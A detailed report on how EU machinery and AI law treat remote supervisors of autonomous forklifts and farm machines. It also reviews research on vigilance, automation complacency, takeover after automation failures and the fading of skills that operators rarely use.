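| View | Information giving a complete and accurate view, plus alerts | Good enough to operate the machine and its tools in complete safety, with aids where direct vision is inadequate |
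| If the connection fails | The machine cannot operate autonomously | The machine stops if no validation signal arrives within a specified time |
| Attention | Occasional, on the most plausible reading | Continuous |

The law is less clear on whether the machine or the driver must detect pedestrians during remote driving. The rule requiring a machine to perform its own safety functions mentions orders given through the supervisory function, but not remote driving. A truck with an autonomous mode will usually have detection devices, and a careful manufacturer would keep them on during remote driving. But if the driver takes over because a scanner is faulty, they may have to drive without it.

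The order to move to a safe position is close to the border between supervising and driving. A supervisor who presses a button and lets the truck plan its own way to a bay is still supervising, but steering it there with a joystick looks like driving, even if the trip takes 20 seconds. Manufacturers would do well to provide the button and make remote driving a separate mode that people enter deliberately.

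One job may therefore need two sets of skills. A supervisor has to interpret alerts, know what the sensors can and cannot detect, and decide whether a restart is safe. A driver has to judge distances through cameras, allow for the stopping distance and the height of the load, and constantly watch for people. Someone who supervises well may rarely drive, and an experienced forklift driver may know little about why a neural network has rejected a pallet. The definitions do not require anyone to have both sets of skills. But a manufacturer that offers supervision and driving at one desk should describe both modes in the instructions and say what training each needs.

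The alternative is to leave out remote driving and send a person to the truck. The remote supervisor then doesn't need a driving skill they would rarely use, but the warehouse needs a trained driver nearby on every shift.

### A law written for drivers

The Directive has no role equivalent to the supervisor. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) explains that the Directive assumes that a driver or operator is responsible for the machine's movement, and does not consider machines without a driver.

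Several of the Directive's safeguards for mobile machinery depend on a driver. The driver needs a good view from the driving position and must be able to slow down and stop the machine. A remote-controlled machine must stop if the driver loses control. These rules make little sense for a truck that nobody is driving. A manufacturer could treat the supervisor as a remote driver, but the design would then assume constant human control, which automation is supposed to make unnecessary. Or it could set these clauses aside and rely on the general duties to assess risks and build reliable controls, which give little guidance on what a supervisor should see or be allowed to do.

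Jean-Christophe Blaise, who heads a machinery safety laboratory at the French research institute INRS, writes in KANBrief's *Driverless mobile machines* (2025) that technology has never fully prevented collisions between mobile machines and people, so safe use has depended on the driver. Driverless machines need another safeguard, and safety scanners cannot cover every situation that a moving machine may meet. Blaise questions whether manufacturers can guarantee compliance with the Regulation until better technology exists. In the meantime, safety depends heavily on how employers organise the site, for example by keeping working areas largely clear and training people.

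Standards have had the same difficulty. In *Machine safety conformance limitations for highly automated and autonomous heavy-duty mobile machinery*, De Koning and Ghabcheloo (2023) found that existing standards did not cover the safety requirements that arise when the machine is in control instead of the operator.

CECE (2021), which represents construction machinery makers, welcomed the move to a regulation but called some of the proposed changes on autonomous mobile machinery overly burdensome.

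The Regulation leaves the gap open for some machines because it excludes agricultural tractors that fall under separate EU law. Piovaccari, Franceschetti and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unmanned Ground Vehicles in Agriculture* that the tractor law does not address autonomous vehicles either. The new rules would normally cover a purpose-built weeding robot, but they may not cover an ordinary tractor with a driverless mode.

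### Driverless machines in open fields

The rules are hardest to apply to farm machines. Few farmers could fence a whole field with guards and interlocked gates, so detection becomes the main protection. In June 2025 KAN, the German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, set out what relying on detection should mean. Its members represent employers, employees, the federal and state governments and the accident insurers.

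KAN's *Safety of highly automated, driverless mobile agricultural machinery* (2025) begins with the benefits. Driverless machines should reduce exposure to dust, heat, pesticides and vibration. They could also prevent many falls, since climbing on and off accounts for at least half of accidents on manually operated farm machines. KAN then makes four demands:

- Manufacturers must define danger zones comprehensively, on the assumption that the public can generally enter them and that other machines may drive in.
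- Machines must detect people "sufficiently reliably", including children and people with impairments. Current assistance systems, which help a driver to notice people, are not good enough.
- The same criteria apply to a tractor together with whatever it pulls or carries. If the tractor's safety system finds the combination unsafe, it should prevent the tractor from moving off.
- Test dummies must represent adults and children in everyday clothes, standing, kneeling and lying down.

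None of the four gives a supervisor any part in protecting people. KAN also insists that technical measures come before organisational ones, so a farmer watching a camera view from the kitchen could not make up for weak detection. This agrees with section 3.3 of the Regulation. Under this rule, some machines may be unusable until sensors improve, or may have to work only where people cannot get in.

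KAN does not define what level of reliability counts as "sufficiently reliably". KANBrief's *Driverless* (2025) explains that the experts who met to draft the principles deliberately left the technical details to standards committees and talks with manufacturers, so that those details would reflect current good practice. That is reasonable for a policy paper, but it leaves manufacturers without a defined level of reliability to test against.

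Manufacturers have set out their positions without answering KAN directly. CEMA (2025) says that the legal framework for autonomous machinery exists but that the technical standards for assessing its risks are still being developed. It is wary of pressure for outside validation and wants lean rules for products that sell in small numbers and change quickly. It also says that farmers often lack the skills to operate and maintain robots, and calls for more training. If farmers do lack these skills, manufacturers should be cautious about designs that need an expert supervisor on every farm.

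The clearest difference concerns what to test. *Rechtliche Grundlagen* (Hipp and Hummel, 2024), a presentation for the German manufacturers' association VDMA that predates KAN's paper, says that planned sensor tests are "not specifically about detecting people, but about protecting people". The tests would give the probability that a certain sensor and its software detect a defined object at a given distance in a given situation. The two approaches are compatible if the objects include a child lying in tall grass, because a machine that stops for anything of that size does not need to identify it as a child. KAN's "sufficiently reliably" includes no such probability, although somebody still has to decide what figure is high enough.

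Existing test protocols differ on the same point. Piovaccari and colleagues compare a Japanese protocol for tractors, which uses one standard obstacle for both people and objects, with a French set that has a separate test for people. In the French test, the robot has to stop before touching a heated child dummy that is standing or lying in the field or between orchard rows. The Japanese protocol also assumes that an operator in or near the field is supervising, which is a very different job from supervising several machines from an office.

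Both protocols draw on ISO 18497, the international standard for automated farm machinery, which ISO revised in 2024. DIN's *Landmaschinen und Traktoren* (2025), the German edition of the standard's first part, relates the standard to the requirements of the Directive, not those of the Regulation. The Directive has no rules on supervisors.

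## Human oversight under the AI Act and its move into machinery law

The Machinery Regulation specifies which orders a remote supervisor may give but contains little on whether the supervisor is competent. The EU's general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), goes further. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent people. Both articles were going to apply to AI that performs safety functions in machines. In July 2026, before they took effect, the EU exempted machinery from them and instructed the European Commission to add similar requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must carry over Article 14 but does not have to carry over Article 26.

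### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Under the AI Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system and sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses the system. Both definitions are in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. For an autonomous forklift, the provider is usually the manufacturer and the deployer is usually the warehouse company. AI in a product is high-risk if the product law requires third-party assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. The neural network that detects people in front of the forklift would normally be high-risk, but the one that recognises pallets probably would not, unless its mistakes could endanger somebody.

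The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of its online edition of the Act, sets out what the provider must enable an overseer to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

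The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. A forklift manufacturer might show the supervisor what each truck's detector has picked up, warn in the manual that the detector often misses people lying down, and provide a stop button.

The duty on automation bias is limited because it covers only awareness, and a supervisor can know about the tendency and still give in to it. All five duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 gives no figures for response times or for how many systems one person may oversee.

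Letting a supervisor override a safety function can be dangerous. Stopping a truck that the detector would have let through is harmless, but driving on when the detector reports a person could injure someone. The Machinery Regulation already prevents a remote supervisor from overriding the detector to drive on. When the Commission adapts Article 14 to machines, it will presumably have to allow only overrides that make the machine act more cautiously.

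The two laws also differ in what the person oversees, which is the truck in machinery law and the AI system inside it in Article 14. A detector makes its decisions in a fraction of a second, so nobody can check each one as it happens. Overseeing it means noticing over days or weeks that it stops for shadows, or has twice missed someone in a dark jacket, and then taking the truck out of service. A safety engineer with access to the logs is probably better placed to do this than a supervisor with eight trucks.

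The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms that the July 2026 amendment did not change this wording. In a warehouse, it would mean a supervisor who knows what the detector misses, has practised restarting trucks, may stop them in the busiest hour without asking a manager, and has someone on the floor to send. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a risk, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell workers before introducing it. But they may organise their own resources, so even Article 26 sets no limit on the number of trucks per supervisor.

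### From Section A to Section B

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of EU product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, alongside the product law. Section B also includes the laws on aircraft, cars and tractors, among others. Almost none of the AI Act applies to products in Section B, and manufacturers have to meet the Act's requirements only if the product law adopts them.

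To replace the lost requirements, the Omnibus obliges the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must do this through delegated acts, which it can issue by itself unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. These delegated acts must reflect Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which covers risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also reflect Article 17 on quality management, Article 19 on keeping logs, Article 72 on monitoring after sale and Article 73 on reporting serious incidents.

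The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that by two more, so the Commission would have to adopt the acts by about the start of April 2028 to be sure of meeting the deadline. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wrote in Social Europe in August 2026 that the Commission had launched a proposal to add the AI requirements. However, IBF Solutions, which sells software for CE marking, still described the delegated acts as "envisaged" on 11 November, and the Commission does not appear to have published a draft by early December.

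### The rules until August 2028

| Date of sale | What the manufacturer must comply with |
|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | The Machinery Directive, which has no requirements specific to AI |
| From 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its rules on self-evolving behaviour and on supervisors of autonomous mobile machines |
| From 2 December 2027 | The same, plus the AI Act's high-risk requirements for any system on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses |
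| From 2 August 2028 at the latest | The Machinery Regulation with the new AI requirements, including human oversight; the AI Act still covers the listed uses |

Until the delegated acts apply, the manufacturer of a people detector does not have to meet Article 14 or an equivalent. The detector is still subject to machinery law, and Eurogip stresses that the essential requirements apply in full. From January 2027, section 1.2.1 of the Regulation's annex will require self-evolving control systems to stay within a defined task and movement space and to remain correctable at all times. Software that performs a safety function must also record data about its safety-related decisions, and these records must be kept for a year.

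The separate list in Annex III of the AI Act includes software that evaluates workers' performance or allocates tasks according to their behaviour, which some fleet management systems may do. It also includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Articles 14 and 26 apply in full to these uses from December 2027. A control-room operator who relies on safety-related AI in a gas network will therefore have a clearer right to training and authority than someone who supervises forklifts.

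Until the EU cites machinery standards on high-risk AI, a system that complies with the relevant AI Act standards is presumed to meet the Machinery Regulation's requirements on high-risk AI. This presumption is of little use at present. The European standards bodies announced the first such standard in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), and the EU cited it on 14 October 2026. It covers providers' quality management, so it gives engineers no guidance on designing a supervisor's screen. The other standards were still in development, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026. The standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The presumption also concerns requirements that will not exist until the delegated acts apply, so for now the standards mainly help manufacturers prepare.

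A draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is more relevant to supervisors. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the German edition, which was open for comment until 7 October. The draft separates measures for reviewing a system's work afterwards, intervening after an alert and monitoring continuously. It has clauses on reaction time, overload and situations where nobody can intervene in real time. A machine manufacturer that chose continuous monitoring would have to reconcile it with the principle that monitoring should not require lengthy concentration.

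If a product model was on sale before the high-risk rules start to apply, the AI Act exempts new units of it until the design changes significantly. The Omnibus does not specify whether the machinery rules will include the same exemption. If they do, a warehouse could buy a new forklift in 2030 whose people detector never had to meet the oversight requirements.

### Who makes sure the supervisor is competent?

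The duties that the Commission must carry over all fall on the provider. Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, is in the same section of the AI Act as Articles 17 and 19, but the legislators left it out. One reasonable explanation is that the Commission can only amend Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which covers machines, not employers. It probably could not use that power to tell a warehouse company whom to assign to oversight.

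Article 26 does not apply directly either, because the amended Article 2(2) omits both it and Article 4 from the provisions that apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Those provisions are only the classification rule in Article 6(1), Article 60a on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mostly amend other laws or deal with transition and review. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments, can also apply once the product law has incorporated the high-risk requirements.

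Article 4 of the AI Act sets a general duty on training. The Omnibus weakened it. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Because of Article 2(2), the duty covers AI in machinery only when that AI is not high-risk. For example, a company must support the AI literacy of the person who responds to a bin-picking robot's prompts, but it has no such duty for the AI its forklifts use to avoid hitting people.

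In practice the gap is smaller, because the same forklift probably also uses AI to recognise pallets, and Article 4 applies to that system. The exclusion has arguably not taken effect yet, because the rule that classifies a people detector as high-risk applies only from August 2028. Until then, Article 4 would cover every AI system in a machine.

That leaves the law on health and safety at work. The EU's Framework Directive obliges employers to ensure workers' safety and health in every aspect related to work (EPRS, 2026). The more specific *Directive 2009/104/EC* (European Union, 2009) covers work equipment. Its definition of using equipment includes starting and stopping it, so a remote supervisor who restarts a truck is using work equipment.

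Article 9 of that directive requires employers to ensure that workers who use equipment receive "adequate training", including on its risks. *What is the legal requirement for training in Europe?*, by the aerial work platform trade body IPAF, quotes the clause in full. Employers must also take ergonomic principles fully into account and tell workers about foreseeable abnormal situations, according to legalblog.ie's *Work Equipment [EU]*. Article 3 of *Directive 2009/104/EC* adds that employers must consider the specific working conditions when they choose equipment and minimise any risks they cannot remove. A labour inspector could use these clauses against a company that puts an untrained person in charge of eight trucks.

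The directive does not replace all of Article 26(2). It covers training well and, through the duties on ergonomics and risk, partly covers support. It does not expressly require employers to check that the training has made anyone competent, and it barely addresses authority. The Framework Directive entitles workers to act against serious and imminent danger when they cannot reach their superior, but that is much narrower than permission to stop a fleet because something looks wrong. An annex to the work equipment directive reserves the driving of self-propelled equipment for workers with appropriate training. This rule would cover a supervisor who switches to remote driving, but it does not mention supervision.

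These directives generally do not cover supervisors who have no employer, such as a self-employed farmer with a weeding robot, even if the public can walk into the field.

The omission also affects what investigators can find out after an accident. Article 19, which the delegated acts must reflect, requires providers to keep the logs under their control. If a forklift stores its logs on the warehouse company's server, the duty to keep them falls on the deployer under Article 26(6), which the Commission does not have to include in the delegated acts. The one-year records under the Machinery Regulation only partly fill the gap, because they are kept so that authorities can check conformity, and the clause requiring them gives workers' safety representatives no right to see them.

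The employer's duty to make sure that a supervisor is competent comes mainly from a 2009 directive that each member state has turned into national law. Member states may go further, and the AI Act expressly allows laws that are more favourable to workers. According to IBF Solutions, breaches of the AI Act's ordinary obligations can cost a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, while penalties under work equipment law depend on the country.

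New legislation might eventually help. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* describes a planned law under which the Commission is revising the directives on workplaces and display screens. Remote supervisors work at display screens, so better rules could reduce their fatigue, but a duty to ensure competence in overseeing AI would need a separate provision. In a statement published by industriAll Europe, the federation of industrial trade unions, ETUC's deputy general secretary Isabelle Schömann called for the Quality Jobs Act to include legislation specifically on AI at work.

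### Arguments over the move

The Omnibus justifies the change on the grounds that the two laws could overlap and that the rules for AI-enabled machinery needed simplifying. Eurogip gives the example of an anti-collision device that uses AI. Before the change, its manufacturer might have faced one conformity assessment under the AI Act and another, for the whole machine, under the Machinery Regulation.

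ETUC replies that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. A recital in the Omnibus supports this by listing three provisions that let manufacturers combine their work on AI with their existing risk and quality management. Some duplication would still have remained, because a manufacturer would have had to apply two sets of definitions and standards to the same scanner, and the notified body would eventually have needed a separate designation under the AI Act. The move is therefore better justified by simplicity than by the need to avoid double assessment.

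ETUC's main complaint is that protections which applied directly now have to wait until the Commission writes new ones, but the high-risk requirements had not yet begun to apply to machinery. They were due in August 2027, and the Omnibus postponed them to August 2028 for all products in Annex I, so the move to Section B adds no delay if the Commission is on time. If it is late, manufacturers will have no such requirements until the Commission adopts them, whereas under Section A the requirements would have taken effect on the set date without any further decision.

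The unions also fear that the new requirements will be weaker. Before the Omnibus was adopted, industriAll Europe wrote to EU institutions asking for a binding clause against any reduction in protection. It also asked whether the Commission had assessed the effects on worker safety, and what evidence showed that the existing arrangement burdened manufacturers disproportionately. The final text requires "a level of protection consistent with" the AI Act. This constrains the Commission, but less strictly than the rule for products that stay in Section A, where it may relax AI Act requirements only if the product law gives "an equivalent or higher level of protection".

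KAN, the German commission that set out demands for farm machines, raised a similar concern about medical devices. Its *Proposed amendments to the AI Act* warned that moving them to Section B would leave their high-risk AI subject to significantly fewer requirements. For machinery, *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* gives the usual reply that the protection has only moved. That is fair for the provider's duties if the European Commission copies them faithfully, but machinery law does not provide for the deployer's duties.

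The definition of a safety component is also disputed. ETUC worries that a narrower definition could exclude AI-supported emergency braking on a forklift. The Omnibus definition should still include it, because emergency braking is meant to prevent injury, and a component also counts if its failure endangers people. The risk comes from the accompanying recital, which excludes AI that serves solely for "user assistance" and lets the provider determine the system's purpose. A provider could market alert-ranking software as user assistance, even though a person's safety might depend on which alert a supervisor sees first.

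Industry has previously sought to postpone conformity assessment for machines using AI. ETUC responded that the growing use of self-evolving and remotely accessible machines made the assessment more necessary.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system but does not define the word. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. It starts from the premise that oversight is meant to reduce risk, and concludes that an overseer needs causal power, epistemic access (the relevant knowledge), self-control and fitting intentions. The table applies these conditions to a forklift supervisor.

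| Condition | What the supervisor needs | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A stop order that takes effect before the harm does | A slow connection, or a rule that only the shift manager may stop trucks |
| Epistemic access | Knowledge of what the truck is doing, what its detector misses and what a restart would lead to | A frozen camera view, or a manual that leaves out the detector's weaknesses |
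| Self-control | The ability to make a decision and carry it out | Fatigue, panic or too many alerts at once |
| Fitting intentions | A real aim of preventing harm | A bonus for pallets moved per hour |

Article 14 deals mainly with causal power and knowledge, since the provider can design the controls and the display. It addresses self-control only where it mentions automation bias. The authority and support required by Article 26(2) would strengthen causal power and self-control, which is one reason the omission of that article matters. Neither article addresses the overseer's intentions, which an employer can easily undermine by setting a badly chosen target.

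Sterz and colleagues also argue that an overseer is effective exactly when that person is morally responsible for the outcome and has fitting intentions. A supervisor who could not have known about the danger, or could not have stopped the truck in time, was therefore not an effective safeguard and is not to blame. This gives some philosophical support to ETUC's demand that responsibility stay with those who design, manufacture and deploy the technology.

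The definition requires "sufficient" causal power and "suitable" epistemic access but sets no threshold for either, and how much is enough depends on the machine. A supervisor might also meet all four conditions for most of a shift but fail to meet one during the ten seconds when intervention is needed.

### Why a checklist is a poor test

An auditor could check compliance with Article 14 by asking whether a forklift has a stop button, whether its manual explains the detector's limits, and whether the training covers automation bias. The forklift could pass every check while its supervisor, three hours into a night shift, confirms each restart without looking.

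In *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which are expensive and depend heavily on context. They also point out that the standards to test against are hard to put into measurable terms, and that it is unclear when a changed system needs a new test. An update that halves the number of false alerts might make a supervisor more attentive to the remaining alerts, or more inclined to assume that the machine is safe whenever there is no alert.

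Small manufacturers can afford checklists, and different auditors can reach the same result with them. A failed item is useful evidence that oversight is inadequate, since nobody can oversee a truck effectively without a way to stop it. A pass is much weaker evidence that oversight works, because the items describe the equipment and the paperwork rather than what the person does with them.

Experiments can answer that question, but they take a long time when the events are rare. To show with 95% confidence that supervisors miss fewer than one in 20 critical alerts, a manufacturer would need at least 59 independent trials with no misses. If the trials resemble a quiet shift, with one such alert every few hours, testing one version of the software would take several weeks. The result would also hold only for similar staffing, so a test with three trucks per supervisor would not show that the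 same person can manage eight.

The draft standard on human oversight includes a clause on testing for automation bias, which suggests that it is meant to be more than a checklist. But standards are voluntary, and the Commission has not yet decided what the human oversight requirement for machines will be. It could require manufacturers to provide evidence that supervisors can do the task under the staffing and working conditions in the instructions, or copy the five abilities from Article 14 and let each manufacturer decide how to prove them.

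## Experiments on long watches, late takeovers and fading skills

A manufacturer that must show that people can supervise its machine can draw on almost 80 years of experiments. Psychologists have measured how long people can watch for rare signals, how often they miss failures in a system that usually works, how well they take over from it, and how fast they forget procedures they rarely use. Most of the experiments used simple tasks and people with no experience of the job, so researchers still disagree about what the results mean for operators in real control rooms.

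### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained how these problems are connected. The paper is about process plants, with some examples from aircraft, but most of it applies to any machine that runs by itself until something goes wrong.

The argument begins with designers who regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers couldn't automate, which may have little to do with one another or with what people are good at. These are the "left over tasks" that the European Commission's guidance later warned about. In practice, the operator has to check that the automation is working and, when it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced.

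Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. An operator who has only watched the plant for a long time may have become a novice again. Such an operator also finds it hard to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. Because people usually take over when something is already wrong, they need more skill than the job used to require.

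Knowledge fades in a similar way. To deal with an unusual fault, operators have to understand the process well enough to invent a response. They build this understanding by acting and seeing what happens, and can retrieve it easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

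Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the plant. Operators who controlled the process manually sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who must respond quickly to an alarm has no such preparation and has to decide with very little information.

The operator still has to check that the automation is working. People cannot watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour, so an alarm system has to do the watching, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm system fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a computer makes decisions faster and with more information than a person could, the person cannot check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

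Bainbridge concluded that automation gives people a task that only someone in continuous control can do. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

The argument applies more to some machines than to others. Bainbridge herself recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, and for an autonomous forklift it usually is. An aircraft has to keep flying while the pilot works out what is wrong, but a forklift can stand in the aisle for five minutes. Its supervisor rarely needs to react fast, but still needs skill to diagnose the fault and recover the machine. Frequent alarms also give operators practice, so a supervisor whose forklifts get stuck 20 times a day may stay quite competent.

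### Half an hour at the clock

The half-hour limit comes from wartime and post-war research on people watching for rare signals. Noyes describes a test that Norman Mackworth devised in 1948 for British military personnel. They watched a clock-like device that moved in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. According to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock*, there were about 12 double steps every half-hour, and a watch usually lasted two hours.

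Mackworth compared long sessions with two half-hour sessions separated by a half-hour break. In the long sessions, people missed many more double steps after the first 30 minutes and took longer to respond, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the watch. The break fully restored performance. In further experiments, detection improved when Mackworth shortened the working periods or told people how well they were doing. Amphetamines also helped in the short term.

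The European Commission's guidance also uses the 30-minute figure, which marks a decline in performance. Bainbridge went beyond the evidence when she called effective watching after that point "impossible", because Mackworth's participants still caught some of the signals. However, a person who catches only some signals is a poor safeguard in a safety task.

The size of the decline depends on the signal as well as the time. Across 37 later experiments with simple signals, the proportion people detected depended mainly on how well they did at the start, the kind of signal and how long they watched. Designers can influence all three. A supervisor who can barely make out a trailing strap at the start of a shift will probably do badly at the end, so a sharper camera may help as much as an extra break.

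Mackworth's signals were also fairly frequent, at one every two and a half minutes on average. A supervisor may wait hours for a truck to do something dangerous that it doesn't report. On the other hand, real work is more varied than watching a clock, but researchers have still found the vigilance decrement in semi-automated train operation, industrial process control and the detection of computer intrusions.

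### Steady automation and missed failures

Giving people other work should prevent some of the boredom, but *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports a different problem among busy people.

In two experiments, 40 participants worked through four half-hour sessions of a computer-based flight simulation. They tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to notice. The proportion it caught stayed either high or low throughout for some participants, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others.

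After about 20 minutes, people using automation whose reliability stayed constant were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. High reliability does not fully explain this, because in one of the constant conditions the automation caught relatively few malfunctions. People seem to have stopped checking the automation once its behaviour gave them no reason to keep adjusting how much they relied on it.

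The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. Participants then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied. This is compatible with Mackworth's results, because each session ended at about the time his participants' performance began to fall.

The two sets of experiments show why the supervisor's job is difficult to design. A person who only watches becomes less effective after half an hour, and a person with other work may stop checking sooner. Giving the person other work until the machine alerts them, as in the robot cell, avoids both problems only if the machine can detect when it needs help.

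Deliberately making a machine less predictable would be a poor remedy. Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failure rate makes operators lose trust in it. She cited a study in which operators performed worse with computer assistance, because they still made all the decisions and checking the computer added to their workload. Test alerts that the system afterwards identifies as tests might keep people checking without damaging their trust, but a manufacturer would have to try this with its own users.

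### Taking over from a system that has failed

A person who notices a failure promptly may still handle it badly. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people who used an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, for a navigation task. When the system failed, participants had to decide for themselves, and they took longer in the conditions where they had lower situation awareness.

Endsley and Kiris varied how much control people kept, which considerably affected how much awareness those people lost. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, which is a different problem from inattention. A supervisor who approves every route the fleet software proposes has seen all the routes, but may remember less about them than someone who chose them.

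Other researchers compared different degrees of automation in the same way, with varying results. A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 such experiments. The stages of a task were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and the degree of automation was higher if the system did more of the work at a given stage or took over later stages. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, later summarised the result with the saying about trees that the higher they are, the harder they fall. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while it worked. When it failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse and had less situation awareness.

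The meta-analysis reported these relationships as rank correlations, which run from -1 to 1. The degree of automation had an average correlation of 0.51 with routine performance and -0.34 with performance after the automation broke down, which nine of the studies measured. The evidence on situation awareness was less consistent. Of the 11 studies that measured it, five found a loss, four found no effect, and two found an improvement.

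The trade-off was much stronger when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six studies that compared the two kinds of system, the correlations were 0.68 for routine performance and -0.90 after a breakdown, although the second figure appears to rest on only two of the studies. Software that groups a control room's alarms only analyses information, while software that recommends which valve to close chooses an action. An autonomous forklift goes further, since it chooses its path and also drives it.

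These averages are only approximate. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis only ranked the conditions in each experiment by which differences were statistically significant. A small but significant difference therefore counted as much as a large one. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. The analysis supports a general warning about taking over from highly automated systems, but a manufacturer can't use it to determine how many seconds a supervisor will need.

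### Two weeks without practice

Annette Kluge and her colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany have measured how much of a procedure people forget when they don't use it. Their participants run a simulated plant that separates wastewater into clean water and gas. Starting the plant is a good example of an infrequent task, because operators of a real one may do it only after a shutdown.

*Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress* (Kluge, Silbert and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 76 engineering students learned a 13-step plant start-up. They had to open valves, wait for tanks to fill and switch on heaters in the right order within three minutes. They also had to report the level in one tank every 50 seconds. By the end of the two-hour training, everyone in the analysis had produced at least 200 litres of purified gas. One week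 later, half the students came back for about 30 minutes and started the plant four times with the manual. In the third week, everyone had to start it without help.

Among students who had no refresher and were not under stress, the average fell from 360 litres at the end of training to 127 litres on their first attempt, a loss of about 65%. Among those who had practised in the second week, it fell from 360 to 257 litres, or about 29%. Half an hour of practice therefore prevented more than half of the loss, but the students who practised still did noticeably worse than two weeks earlier.

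By the third attempt, the groups no longer differed significantly. A couple of failed attempts may be harmless if a warehouse supervisor has forgotten how to restart the fleet software after an update, but an operator may get only one attempt in an emergency.

Before the final start-up, half the students in each group had to do a mock job interview and a mental arithmetic test in front of two unresponsive evaluators in white coats. This raised their levels of the stress hormone cortisol but did not significantly reduce the amount of gas they produced. But it made them neglect the tank more. The average number of reports was 3.0 out of three without stress and 2.4 with it among students who had had the refresher, and about 2.1 and 1.6 among the others. An anxious supervisor may likewise free one stuck truck competently but forget the other seven.

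The refresher made no significant difference to the students' scores on a knowledge test about the procedure. A written exam might therefore not reveal that someone had lost the practical skill. But the students took the test after attempting the start-up five times, and Kluge and colleagues acknowledge that those attempts probably reminded them of the answers.

Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared three kinds of refresher in three studies with 80 students each. Each kind took about half an hour:

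- Practice meant starting the plant four times with the manual.
- In the test run, a student started it once without the manual, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on the result.
- Symbolic rehearsal consisted of computer exercises, such as putting the steps in order or finding mistakes, without operating the plant.

One study used the fixed 13-step procedure, another added a branch that made the last steps depend on a temperature, and the third required students to carry out two procedures at once. At the end of training, output typically averaged about 340 litres for the fixed procedure, 380 for the branching one and 470 for the parallel one. The table shows the average output at the first attempt in the third week.

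| Procedure | No refresher | Symbolic rehearsal | Test run | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 83 litres | 113 litres | 135 litres | 207 litres |
| Branching | 19 litres | 1 litre | 160 litres | 106 litres |
| Two in parallel | 44 litres | 157 litres | 159 litres | 294 litres |

Without a refresher, students lost about three-quarters of their output on the fixed procedure and over 90% on the other two. This matters to supervisors because recovering a stuck machine seldom follows a fixed sequence. The next step depends on what has gone wrong, and the other machines may need attention in the meantime.

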